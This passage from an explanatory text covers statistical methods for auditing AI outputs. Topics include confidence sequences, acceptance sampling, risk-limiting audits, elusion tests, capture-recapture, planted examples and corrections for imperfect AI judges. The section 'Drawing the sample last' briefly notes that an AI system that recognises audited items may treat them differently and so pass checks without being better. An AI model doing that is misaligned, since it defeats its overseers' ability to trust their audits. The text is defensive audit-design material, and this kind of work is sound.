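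Ding and Wu warn against treating 0.85% as an upper bound, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some. They apply the rule of three to the largest group, where 40 checks found no errors, and conclude that its error rate could be as high as 7.5%. That would be up to 85 wrong labels, seven times the estimate for all the groups together. If one of those 40 labels had been wrong, the overall estimate would have risen from 0.85% to 2.9%. The reviewers put 44% of their checks into this group, which holds 81% of the tasks. This was sensible for finding mistaken accusations but left the overall error rate uncertain.

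Reviewers sometimes go further and check only the outputs that the AI marked as uncertain. Suppose 50,000 of the million verdicts have low confidence scores and 20% of them are wrong, while 1% of the other 950,000 are wrong. The true error rate is 1.95%, but reviewers who read only the uncertain verdicts will report 20%. If they correct all 50,000 and declare the archive clean, they leave 9,500 errors among the high-confidence verdicts. Choi and colleagues link this to verification bias in medical statistics, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in selected patients. Reviewers can avoid the problem by also grouping outputs by confidence and sampling from every group. This works even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, though reviewers can check fewer outputs if the scores separate good outputs from bad.

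### Stopping when the numbers look good

All these intervals assume that reviewers fix the sample size before they start. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and naturally want to stop once the answer seems clear.

Suppose the county wants to claim that fewer than 1% of its verdicts are wrong. Finding no errors in 300 checks would support the claim at the 95% level, as would one error in 473 or two in 628, provided that the reviewers chose the sample size in advance. But suppose they check 300, continue to 473 and then 628 if they need to, and stop as soon as the result supports the claim. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the claim is false, and any one of these sample sizes, fixed in advance, would wrongly support it at most 5% of the time. Testing the claim at all three raises that risk to 9.3% (4.9% at the first look, another 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the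 third), and each further look would raise it more.

A **confidence sequence** lets reviewers stop checking whenever they like, for any reason, and still have a valid interval for the error rate. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each check, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed versions for finite collections such as an archive.

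One way to build such a sequence is to treat the audit as a bet. The reviewers start with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bet against an error rate of 1%. They guess that the real rate is about 0.2%, so each correct verdict multiplies the fortune by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008, and each error multiplies it by 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2. If the rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. In a fair game that starts at 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, by Ville's inequality. The reviewers can therefore reject 1% as soon as the fortune reaches 20, however often they have checked it. A higher error rate makes the bet worse than fair, so they can reject every higher rate too.

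This takes 373 clean checks instead of 300, and each error adds about 200 more. With one error, the reviewers need 574 checks instead of 473, so being able to stop at any time requires roughly a quarter more work. A bad guess about the real error rate lengthens the audit but doesn't invalidate it. To get a full interval, the reviewers run such a bet on both sides of every possible rate and keep the rates they can't reject.

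Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, compared methods of this kind on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya. They aimed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, at 95.5% confidence. They already had expert labels, so they could replay each sequential audit 100 times.

| Method | Labels to check | Valid at any stopping point? |
|---|---|---|
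| Lin and colleagues' ATLAS, choosing where to look | 603 | Yes |
| The same method, checking labels at random | 814 | Yes |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas' confidence sequence | 4,021 | Yes |
| Ordinary approximate interval | 1,481 | No |
| Strict interval with a guarantee for any data (Serfling) | 4,154 | No |

The first three figures are medians. ATLAS needs fewer checks than an ordinary interval, despite offering a stronger guarantee, because it uses the species and the camera station to predict how experts would correct each label. Only the gap between prediction and correction adds to the uncertainty. The version with 603 checks also selects labels by something close to Neyman's rule, updated as the audit goes on, while keeping some chance of selection for every label. On two other collections, the ordinary interval needed fewer checks than ATLAS, with 748 against 1,394 and 119 against 281.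 The ordinary interval had an unfair advantage in all these comparisons because Lin and colleagues gave it the true variance, which a real auditor would not know.

They also tested an interval that needs fewer checked labels but lacks the any-time guarantee, using a biodiversity score. They stopped each audit once the interval was narrow enough, and in 96 of 100 runs it contained the true score when they stopped. It had contained the true score at every look in only 71 runs, and in 53 when they checked labels at random. Stopping because the interval was narrow therefore did little visible harm, but a landowner who could stop the audit when the score looked high might well have stopped when the interval missed the true score.

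### Factories and elections

Industry and government have relied on small random samples for decades. In acceptance sampling, inspectors draw a sample from each lot and accept or reject the whole lot according to the number of defects they find. The method goes back to the American military's tests of bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle.

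According to the American standards agency, the purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality. The buyer and seller agree on a defect rate that should normally pass and a higher one that should normally fail. In an example from Minitab's software manual, *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, the plan accepts a batch with 1.5% defects 95% of the time and a batch with 10% defects 10% of the time.

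An organisation that receives AI outputs in batches could do the same, for example by checking 300 outputs from each batch and accepting the batch if it finds at most three errors. A batch with an error rate of 0.5% would then pass 93% of the time, compared with 65% at an error rate of 1%, 15% at 2% and 2% at 3%. ASTM's *E2762-10* (2010), an industrial standard, calls this relation between quality and the chance of acceptance the plan's "operating characteristic". Calculating it in advance shows what the plan would let through. About a third of batches with a 1% error rate would fail and about one in seven with a 2% error rate would pass, so this plan is a poor choice if the difference between 1% and 2% matters. What error rate to tolerate is a separate decision that depends on how the outputs will be used.

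Elections are closer to the AI case, because a machine has already processed every item and officials want to know whether to trust it. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, all 50 American states and Washington, D.C. conduct audits after elections. Some use a **risk-limiting audit**, in which auditors draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand (Lindeman and Stark, 2012). The risk limit is the largest chance that they stop before a full count when the reported result is wrong.

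The simplest version works like the bet above. Suppose the machines report 60% for the winner, and the auditors allow for a share of 59%. A statistic starts at 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies it by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and each valid ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. If the statistic passes 9.9, the audit ends with a risk limit of 10%. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough. If the statistic falls below 0.011, officials count every ballot.

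The number of ballots that must be checked to confirm an election result depends heavily on how close the race is and hardly at all on how many votes were cast. In 2008, California counted 13.7 million votes for president, and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1%. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm the win. A 52% share would have required about 3,860.

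The 97 ballots confirm only who won. They would give a very rough estimate of the vote share and no precise estimate of how often the machines misread a ballot. If the sample looks bad, election officials can count all the paper ballots. But nobody can read a million deeds by hand, so the county has to decide beforehand what it will do if the audit fails, such as rerunning the system and auditing the new outputs from scratch.

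### Drawing the sample last

A random sample protects against surprises only if nobody can act on it in advance. If a supplier knows which 300 deeds the county will check, it can have people read those 300 and leave the rest to the machine. An AI system that can recognise the audited items may also handle them differently, whether or not it intends to deceive. In either case the sample is no longer representative, and none of the calculations above apply.

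Election officials can prevent anyone from changing the results to suit the sample by finalizing the results before drawing it. In Merced County, California, auditors in 2011 posted the machine reading of the ballots online before the audit, so that anyone could confirm that it didn't change. Four people then contributed two digits each to a "seed", a starting number from which a public program generates the whole sample. Any observer can use the seed to repeat the draw, but no one can predict the draw without knowing all eight digits. The auditors checked 198 of 7,120 ballots, and all 198 matched the machine reading.

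Dice serve the same purpose on a larger scale. Walker (2026), in *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*, shows Pennsylvania officials rolling ten-sided dice to generate a 20-digit seed. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026), Georgia used 20 such dice to begin audits in a record 20 counties in November 2026, about a week after the vote.

For AI outputs, the equivalent is to save and number every output in a file that the system and its supplier can't alter, and only then roll the dice. The list has to be complete, because an output that isn't on it can't be selected. For the same reason, Lindeman and Stark advise auditors to compare the number of ballots on the list with the official total. Ding and Wu also drew their sample after both rounds of labelling. Their seed, 20261112, looks like a date and would have been easy to guess, but the labels already existed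 by then. Their sample left out the 107 tasks on which the two AI rounds disagreed, so the 0.85% doesn't apply to those.

If reviewers find errors and the supplier fixes the system, reviewers need to draw a new sample from the new outputs. The old sample is no longer secret, and a system adjusted to pass it may be no better on other outputs.

### Rare, severe errors

Suppose 20 of the million verdicts would each cause a serious injustice, such as striking a clause that protects somebody's right to live on the land. A random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5.8% chance. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 139,000 deeds, or 950,000 if there were only one such error. An audit can therefore find no errors and support a low error rate, even if it had almost no chance of including the most serious ones.

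Counting serious errors separately makes the report more informative, and industrial inspectors already distinguish critical, major and minor defects. But the rule of three still applies to each class. If the 300 checks reveal no serious errors, there could still be nearly 10,000.

A low error rate can still have large consequences. Lin and colleagues point out that, in the Kenyan data, mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common, related species may change very little. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. Landowners' payments can depend on this score, and an auditor who reported only the share of wrong labels would have missed how much the errors inflated it.

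Reviewers therefore have to look for severe errors deliberately, by reading as many as they can of the kinds of output in which a mistake would do the most damage. Lindeman and Stark allow election auditors to add targeted samples to the random one. As with any spot-check, the errors found this way don't belong in the error rate. If the dangerous outputs form a small group that a computer can pick out, such as the 2,000 deeds in which the AI proposed to strike more than one clause, people may be able to read the whole group, so they don't need an estimate for it.

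## How can a check find what the AI missed?

A system that finds nothing can still score well on accuracy when relevant items are rare. A county that wants to know how much its system missed therefore has to estimate recall, the share of relevant deeds that the system flagged.

People tend to guess recall from the results they see, and they often guess badly. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) followed two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. They searched just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, using STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved documents containing chosen words. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, which paralegals turned into searches. They read the results and asked for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had over 75% of the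 relevant documents. Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests and found that it averaged 20%, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%.

To find the missed documents, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant material. The lawyers who judged these samples believed they were ordinary search results. The estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so the true recall was probably even lower than 20%.

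The searches failed because nobody could predict the words other people had used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but employees who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One technical system appeared under five different names, and Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing one name to the next. The results still looked good because 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant.

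Later tests of keyword searches mostly gave similar results. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) lists government-run trials in which average recall was 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. It also cites an experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. An AI model that reads every document can recognise a euphemism, so its recall may be far higher. But its users, like the lawyers, see only what the system found.

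### Why flagged items reveal nothing about the rest

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that no analysis of the flagged items alone can put a useful upper limit on the number missed. Suppose a system flags 10,000 of a million documents and a reviewer reads all 10,000. The reviewer would see the same thing whether none of the other 990,000 documents were relevant or all of them were. The reviewer therefore can't report a limit below 990,000, because it would be wrong if all of them were relevant.

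Someone therefore has to read unflagged documents, and a second theorem gives the minimum number. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than m relevant documents remain among N unflagged ones. If the pool has no relevant documents, a useful audit should pass it at least 95% of the time. If it has m or more, the audit should pass it at most 5% of the time.

Take a pool with no relevant documents, in which the auditor reads T documents on average before passing it. Now hide m relevant documents in the pool at random. Each has a T/N chance of being among the documents that the auditor would read, so the chance that the auditor comes across any of them is at most m × T/N. An auditor who comes across none sees exactly what the clean pool would have shown, and passes this one too. The chance of wrongly passing it is therefore at least 0.95 − m × T/N. For that to be no more than 0.05,

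T ≥ 0.9 × N/m.

If the AI left 990,000 documents unflagged, an auditor must check at least 891 of them on average to rule out 1,000 or more misses. A plain random sample takes about 2,960 checks, so a better method could save at most 70% of the work. The minimum applies even if the auditor has read every flagged document and chooses each new document based on the earlier ones. To rule out even one miss, the auditor would have to read at least 891,000 documents, or 90% of the pool.

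The proof assumes that the auditor has no reliable information about where the misses are. If they could occur only in 50,000 handwritten deeds, N would be 50,000 and the work would shrink accordingly. But somebody would have to check the other 940,000 deeds as well, or have some other good reason to believe they contain no misses.

### Sampling the unflagged pool

Lawyers call a random sample of the unflagged pool an **elusion test**, because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the search. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 flagged documents are relevant, and reviewers find no relevant documents in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones. By the rule of three, up to 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1% of the unflagged pool could still be relevant, which is 990 documents. At 95% confidence,

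recall ≥ 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 990) ≈ 90%.

If the reviewers had found one relevant document among the 3,000, the best estimate would be 330 missed documents, but the upper limit would rise to about 1,560 and the guaranteed recall would fall to 85%.

The 90% figure depends on the 9,000 being an exact count. If the county estimated the 9,000 from a sample in which reviewers confirmed 270 of 300 flagged documents, it has to allow for error in both the number found and the number missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the 5% risk between the two samples. If the county gives each sample 2.5%, it can claim that the AI found at least about 8,600 relevant documents and missed at most about 1,220, so recall is at least about 88%.

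The limit is also too low if reviewers miss some relevant documents. In one study that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%. If the county's reviewers matched that average, the upper limit would rise to 990 ÷ 0.59, or about 1,680, and the guaranteed recall would fall to 84%.

A larger problem is that an ordinary elusion test can't detect relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. This problem already affected the quality check in the Redgrave study. ACEDS gives a hypothetical example with five million documents.

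| | Kept by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Random sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column and assumes the reviewers' count of 250,000 is correct, which gives an estimated recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000 = 76%. Using all three samples, the estimated recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000 = 37%.

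The reviewers in this example are unusually bad, but ACEDS also cites a 2024 comparison on real documents, in which elusion tests overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In April 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices refused to accept an elusion test alone and ordered samples from the whole collection. The consultant who wrote the ACEDS article has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in that litigation, so he isn't neutral, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his view. The term "elusion test" also doesn't always mean the same thing. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the "null set" for the test also included documents that reviewers had rejected. A reader of an elusion result therefore needs to know which documents were in the pool.

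The guarantee is much weaker when relevant documents are rare. In the table below, the collection always has a million documents, 90% of flagged documents are relevant, and reviewers find no relevant documents among 3,000 unflagged ones.

| Relevant documents flagged | Misses still plausible | Guaranteed recall | Clean checks needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | about 990 | 90% | about 3,000 |
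| 900 | about 1,000 | 47% | about 29,000 |
| 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | about 238,000 |

In every row, the reviewers can truthfully report that at most 0.1% of unflagged documents are relevant. But in the last row, the system may have missed more than nine in ten relevant documents. A low elusion rate is reassuring only if the number of missed documents it allows is small compared with the number of relevant documents found.

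Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* gives similar rules of thumb. Estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection takes about 400 ÷ prevalence documents, or 400,000 if one document in a thousand is relevant. A test that passes only if reviewers find no missed documents takes about 12 ÷ prevalence, or 12,000. That figure fits a target of 75% recall, where a quarter of the relevant documents are in the unflagged pool and 3 ÷ (prevalence ÷ 4) = 12 ÷ prevalence. But Dimm warns that such a test is likely to fail searches that are good enough. At 90% recall, the 12,000 documents would contain 1.2 missed ones on average, so the search would pass only about 30% of the time.

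### Comparing two searches

When the unflagged pool is too large to sample usefully, checkers can run a second search and see how much its findings overlap with those of the first. Ecologists use this method, called **capture-recapture**, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose two AI passes search a legal code for provisions that require a printed report. The first finds 400 and the second finds 300, with 240 on both lists, and lawyers confirm that all of them belong there. The second pass found 240 of the first pass's 400, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all such provisions, its 300 are 60% of the total, so the total is 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. As a formula,

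estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number in common = 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500.

Together the passes found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 provisions. Both missed an estimated 40 more, which would put the combined list's recall at 460/500, or 92%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read the unflagged provisions.

That should arouse suspicion, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that flagged items alone can't bound the number missed. Capture-recapture gets around this by assuming that the two passes miss items independently. The calculation needs this assumption because it takes the 60% from provisions that the first pass found and also applies it to provisions that the first pass missed.

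Suppose the code contains 700 such provisions, and 200 of them use wording so indirect that neither pass recognises it. The passes work independently on the other 500 and find 80% and 60% of them. They again return 400 and 300 provisions with 240 in common, so the estimate is again 500, which implies that 40 were missed. In fact 240 provisions are missing from the combined list, and its recall is 66%. The second pass found 60% of the provisions that the first had found, but only 60 of the 300 that the first had missed, or 20%.

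The errors don't have to coincide completely to cause trouble. If the passes have recalls r₁ and r₂, and both find a share c of all items, then on average

estimated total ≈ true total × (r₁ × r₂) ÷ c.

The estimate is right when the passes are independent, because c then equals r₁ × r₂. If the passes tend to miss the same items, c is larger and the estimate is too low. In the example, r₁ × r₂ is 4/7 × 3/7 = 0.245, but c is 240/700 = 0.343, so the estimate is 500 when the true total is 700. Two passes by the same model, or by models with similar training, are likely to miss the same items. A keyword search or a human reader may make a better second pass than another AI model, even one with higher recall, if the search or reader misses items for different reasons than the first pass does.

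The estimate can also be too high if the second pass concentrates on places that the first neglected, because the overlap will be small. But shared blind spots are the more common worry, and with them 500 is best read as a minimum. The second pass found 60 provisions that the first had missed, so even without any assumptions, the first pass's recall can't be above 400 ÷ 460, or 87%.

### Planting known items

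Another way to estimate recall is to plant examples whose location the checker knows. Suppose a county adds 100 deeds with unlawful clauses to its archive, and the AI flags 85 of them. The estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 91%. If the AI also flagged 9,000 genuine examples, the archive probably contains about 10,600 (9,000 ÷ 0.85), of which the AI missed about 1,600. Unlike an elusion test, this method works just as well when genuine examples are rare, because the checker decides how many to plant.

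Planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test can overstate the AI's recall. Suppose 70% of the unlawful clauses use standard wording, and the AI finds 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its true recall is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%. A clerk asked to invent 100 clauses will probably write standard ones, and the measured recall will then be 95%. If the AI found 9,000 clauses, the county would believe that it had missed about 470, when the real number is nearly 2,500.

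Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), whose audit of medical scribes appears above, found that realistic planted errors are hard to make. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they removed one fact from each of a set of checked and repaired clinical notes to test whether AI judges notice omissions. But 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

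The planted omissions that survived varied widely in difficulty. One of the two best methods in the study flagged 53% of notes from which a fact had disappeared completely, 28% of notes that kept a fragment of it, and 7% of notes that still stated it elsewhere. It flagged 37% of the whole set, but would have scored 53% on a test with only complete deletions. The apparent recall changed by a factor of seven depending on the type of omission. The 7% may make the method look worse than it is, since a fact stated in another section is arguably hardly missing.

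The best examples to plant are therefore real ones. A county could borrow deeds from a neighbouring archive where people have read everything, or reuse missed deeds that earlier elusion tests turned up. Examples that the AI found are a poor source, because it can already find them. The county also has to keep the AI from recognising the planted deeds by a different font or file date, and remove them after the test.

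### Asking an AI what is missing

All these methods take time or depend on an assumption. An alternative is to give an AI judge the source and the output and ask whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this with 293 notes that lacked a fact and 202 that contained an added or altered one. They compared eight versions of a judge, which differed in the instructions, the form of the answer and how many times the judge was asked.

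First, they measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge from a second model family showed the same pattern.

In ordinary use, a check has no intact note to compare with. Of the versions of the check that gave a numerical score, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of notes without any, a difference small enough to be chance. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones.

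Fox and colleagues argue that a judge can compare an invented statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to examine. They therefore have one model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checks whether the note contains each fact. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact is absent catches 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flags 2.7% of intact ones. A single prompt that tells the model to follow the same steps catches 36.9% and wrongly flags 6.2%. These are large improvements, but even the single prompt misses more than 60% of the notes with omissions.

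The eight judges had to answer without reasoning first, so their scores may understate what current models can do. When the researchers let one of them reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A simpler version of the fact-by-fact method scored 0.79 on the same notes, so reasoning closed only about half the gap. This weakness with omissions may be specific to machines, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

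In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar imbalance outside medicine. They added a wrong entry to some answer keys and removed a right one from others. AI models detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones. Part of that gap reflects how often the models reported errors in correct keys. After subtracting those false alarms, the detection rates were 30% for wrong entries and 9% for missing ones, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero.

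The same study suggests a way around the problem for some tasks. Models did poorly when asked to list every word in a set that met a simple condition, such as having more than eight letters. They did almost perfectly when they wrote the condition as a small program and ran it on every word. If a legislature wants every provision that contains a particular phrase, a program can search for the phrase without skipping anything. But no simple rule identifies every provision that *in effect* requires a printed report, so a model has to judge each provision separately.

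Gaps in the reference material can mislead an AI judge too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judges checked whether cited documents were still in force, using a publisher's record of replacements. With a complete record, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some of the entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations to the affected documents than they had from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention the gap. This happened even when the judges read only that no replacement was listed, which was true. Labeling the record as incomplete or unverified brought three of the four judges most of the way back to how they had performed with the texts alone, including the false alarms.

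## Can a second AI reduce the checking that people must do?

An AI judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if people know how often it makes them. Suppose a county has a second model check all one million verdicts on its deeds, and this judge accepts 92% of them. Some of the accepted verdicts are wrong, so the county can't treat 92% as the accuracy of the million verdicts.

Suppose the judge accepts 98% of right verdicts (its true acceptance rate) and 60% of wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). Then

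acceptance rate = true acceptance rate × accuracy + false acceptance rate × (1 − accuracy).

Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) = (0.92 − 0.60) ÷ (0.98 − 0.60) ≈ 84%.

In a batch of 1,000 verdicts, 842 would be right and 158 wrong. The judge would accept 825 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, or 920 in all. The correction from 920 to 842 uses the **Rogan-Gladen estimator**, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

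The raw rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Its raw rate is too high for any system with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for any system above that.

The correction can be large when the judge is looking for something rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. With these error rates, the formula leaves a raw match rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%.

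To use the correction, people have to measure the judge's two acceptance rates. The false acceptance rate is hard to measure because it requires wrong verdicts, and a random sample of 300 deeds would contain only about 47. If the judge accepted 60% of those, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 73%. That uncertainty alone would put the accuracy anywhere from 88% to 76%.

The formula magnifies such errors because it divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance grows with the inverse square of that gap. The paper also warns against measuring a judge on one system's outputs and applying the results to another's. If the judge accepts 70% of a new system's errors instead of 60%, the same 92% acceptance rate means an accuracy of 79%. Rewording the judge's instructions also requires new measurements,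 because a few sentences greatly changed the verdicts in the scribe audit.

The correction fails completely if the judge flags no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handled transactions, in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. With nothing flagged, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the defect rate can't be above zero, whatever the judge's error rates.

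### Measuring the judge's bias on a sample

**Prediction-powered inference** avoids the division. The judge marks every output, and people mark a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's marks. The average difference between the two sets of marks in the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the checkers then remove from the judge's result for the whole collection:

estimated accuracy = judge's acceptance rate on all outputs + (right outputs in the sample according to people − outputs in the sample that the judge accepted) ÷ sample size.

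Suppose people mark 300 of the county's million verdicts, with these results:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked it right | 247 | 5 | 252 |
| People marked it wrong | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 277 | 23 | 300 |

The judge accepted 25 more verdicts than people did, so its bias is about 8.3 percentage points, and the estimated accuracy is 92.0% − 8.3% = 83.7%.

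The people's marks alone give 252 ÷ 300 = 84.0%. The judge's verdicts show whether the sample was typical. It accepted 92.3% of the sample but 92.0% of the collection, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average, so the estimate drops by 0.3 points to 83.7%. A judge that accepted everything would be useless, but it would leave the estimate at 84.0% because both rates would be 100%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would require dividing by zero in that case.

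A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the 0.3-point adjustment by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the people's. With a weight of zero, the judge has no influence on the estimate. The table below shows each method's standard error for the county's judge, assuming the true accuracy and acceptance rates are those in the first example.

| What the county does with 300 human marks | Standard error, in percentage points |
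|---|---|
| Counts them and ignores the judge | 2.1 |
| Uses them for the Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.5 |
| Uses prediction-powered inference | 1.9 |
| Uses PPI++ with the best weight | 1.8 |

The county would do worse with the Rogan-Gladen correction than with no judge at all. The correction uses the 300 marks only to estimate the judge's two acceptance rates, and leaves out the most direct evidence of accuracy, that people found 252 of the 300 right. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the correction has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong marks, no standard method can beat PPI++ with the best weight.

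Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two AI models' answers. They used 10% of the human votes to correct two AI judges on three pairs of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which makes them nearly useless, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Without any correction, the intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The paper did not report results from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, those 41 to 49 votes give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so it is doubtful that these rather weak judges saved any human work.

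### Unequal samples and further analysis

**Design-based supervised learning** applies the same idea when reviewers check some outputs more heavily than others, or when researchers want to use the AI's labels in a further analysis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who have AI models label large collections of text. Each output gets a corrected value:

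corrected value = prediction + (human mark − prediction) ÷ probability of being checked.

Outputs that nobody checked keep the prediction, which can be the AI's own label or the result of a statistical model that combines the label with other facts about the document. Researchers fit that model on a different part of the data from the documents it predicts, so that a document's human mark never influences the prediction for that document.

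The corrected values of single outputs can look absurd. Suppose the AI accepts 100 wrong verdicts, giving each a value of 1, and reviewers check each with 1% probability. On average they check one, mark it 0, and give it a corrected value of 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.01 = −99. The other 99 keep their value of 1, so the total is 99 − 99 = 0, the true number of right verdicts. Researchers can average the corrected values or use them in a regression, for example to find out whether errors are more common in older deeds.

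The method requires every output to have a known, nonzero probability of being checked, which rules out spot-checks. The judge doesn't need to be accurate, though a better judge gives narrower intervals. Most studies assume that reviewers fix the sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), but newer versions of the method let them choose which outputs to check next based on earlier marks.

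Skipping the correction is risky even with good labels. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction can help a lot even with very few human marks. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that 25 expert labels were enough for intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks, including those where the AI's labels were worst. That is still short of the usual 95%, and the formulas for the intervals are approximations that are less reliable with so few marks.

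All of these methods treat the human marks as correct. If reviewers overlook errors, the correction will adjust the judge to match their mistakes. Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct for reviewers' errors, using their acceptance rates. Someone has to measure those rates on outputs that experts have adjudicated, which adds uncertainty. The accuracy can't be determined from one fallible mark per output if the reviewers' reliability is unknown.

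### When a judge saves human work

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested how often an AI judge reduces the number of human marks needed. Eight AI models answered multiple-choice questions, and each model judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The text questions came from MMLU-Pro and the questions with images came from MMMU-Pro. The known answers in these benchmarks took the place of human marks.

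For each pair, the researchers compared the marks needed to estimate accuracy directly with the marks needed to calibrate the judge for a Rogan-Gladen correction of equal precision. If A is the accuracy, and t and f are the judge's true and false acceptance rates, then

direct marks ÷ calibration marks = A(1 − A)(t − f)² ÷ [A√(t(1 − t)) + (1 − A)√(f(1 − f))]².

The judge saves marks if the ratio is above 1. For the county's judge the ratio is 0.5, so calibrating the judge takes about twice as many marks as working without it. The judge accepts 60% of wrong verdicts, and it would have to accept at most about 44% to need no more marks than working without it.

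Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 had a ratio of only 0.25 when it judged GPT-5.5, although 84% of its judgements were correct. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

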